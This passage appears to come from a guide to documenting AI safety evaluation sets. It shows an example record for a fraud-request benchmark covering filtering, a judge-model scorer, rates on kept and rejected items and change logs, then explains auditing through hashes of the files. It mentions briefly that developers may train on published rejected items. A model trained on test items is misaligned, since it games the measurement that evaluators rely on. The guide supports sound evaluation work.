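| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Requests for help with fraud, in English, as single messages |
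| Known gaps before filtering | Other languages, long conversations |
| Starting set | 10,000 prompts, with the source of each |
| Rules, in order | Two reviewers must agree that the prompt asks for help with fraud |
| Excluded share | 0.3 overall; phishing 0.1, forged documents 0.2, sales claims 0.67 |
| Scorer | Judge model and version, its instructions, the threshold, and the treatment of refusals and unclear responses |
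| Rate on the kept set | 1% (70 of 7,000) |
| Sample of rejects | 5 of 50 unsafe, drawn at random |
| Estimated overall rate | 3.7% (2.0% to 7.1%) |
| Changes since release | Date, reason, items affected, and scores before and after |

If models' answers helped to select the items, the page also needs details of the panel of models used. The estimate of the overall rate applies to one model on one date, so a team that tests a new model has to run it on the sampled rejects too. Keeping the same 50 rejects makes models easier to compare, although developers may eventually train on them if they become public.

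Some teams can't publish their rejected items because the prompts are dangerous or come from private conversations. They can still publish the counts and the results on the sample, and let a trusted outsider inspect the files. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. ScopeCard records hashes for the released files. If a team also publishes hashes of its rejected items at release, an auditor who gets access years later can check whether anyone has edited them since.
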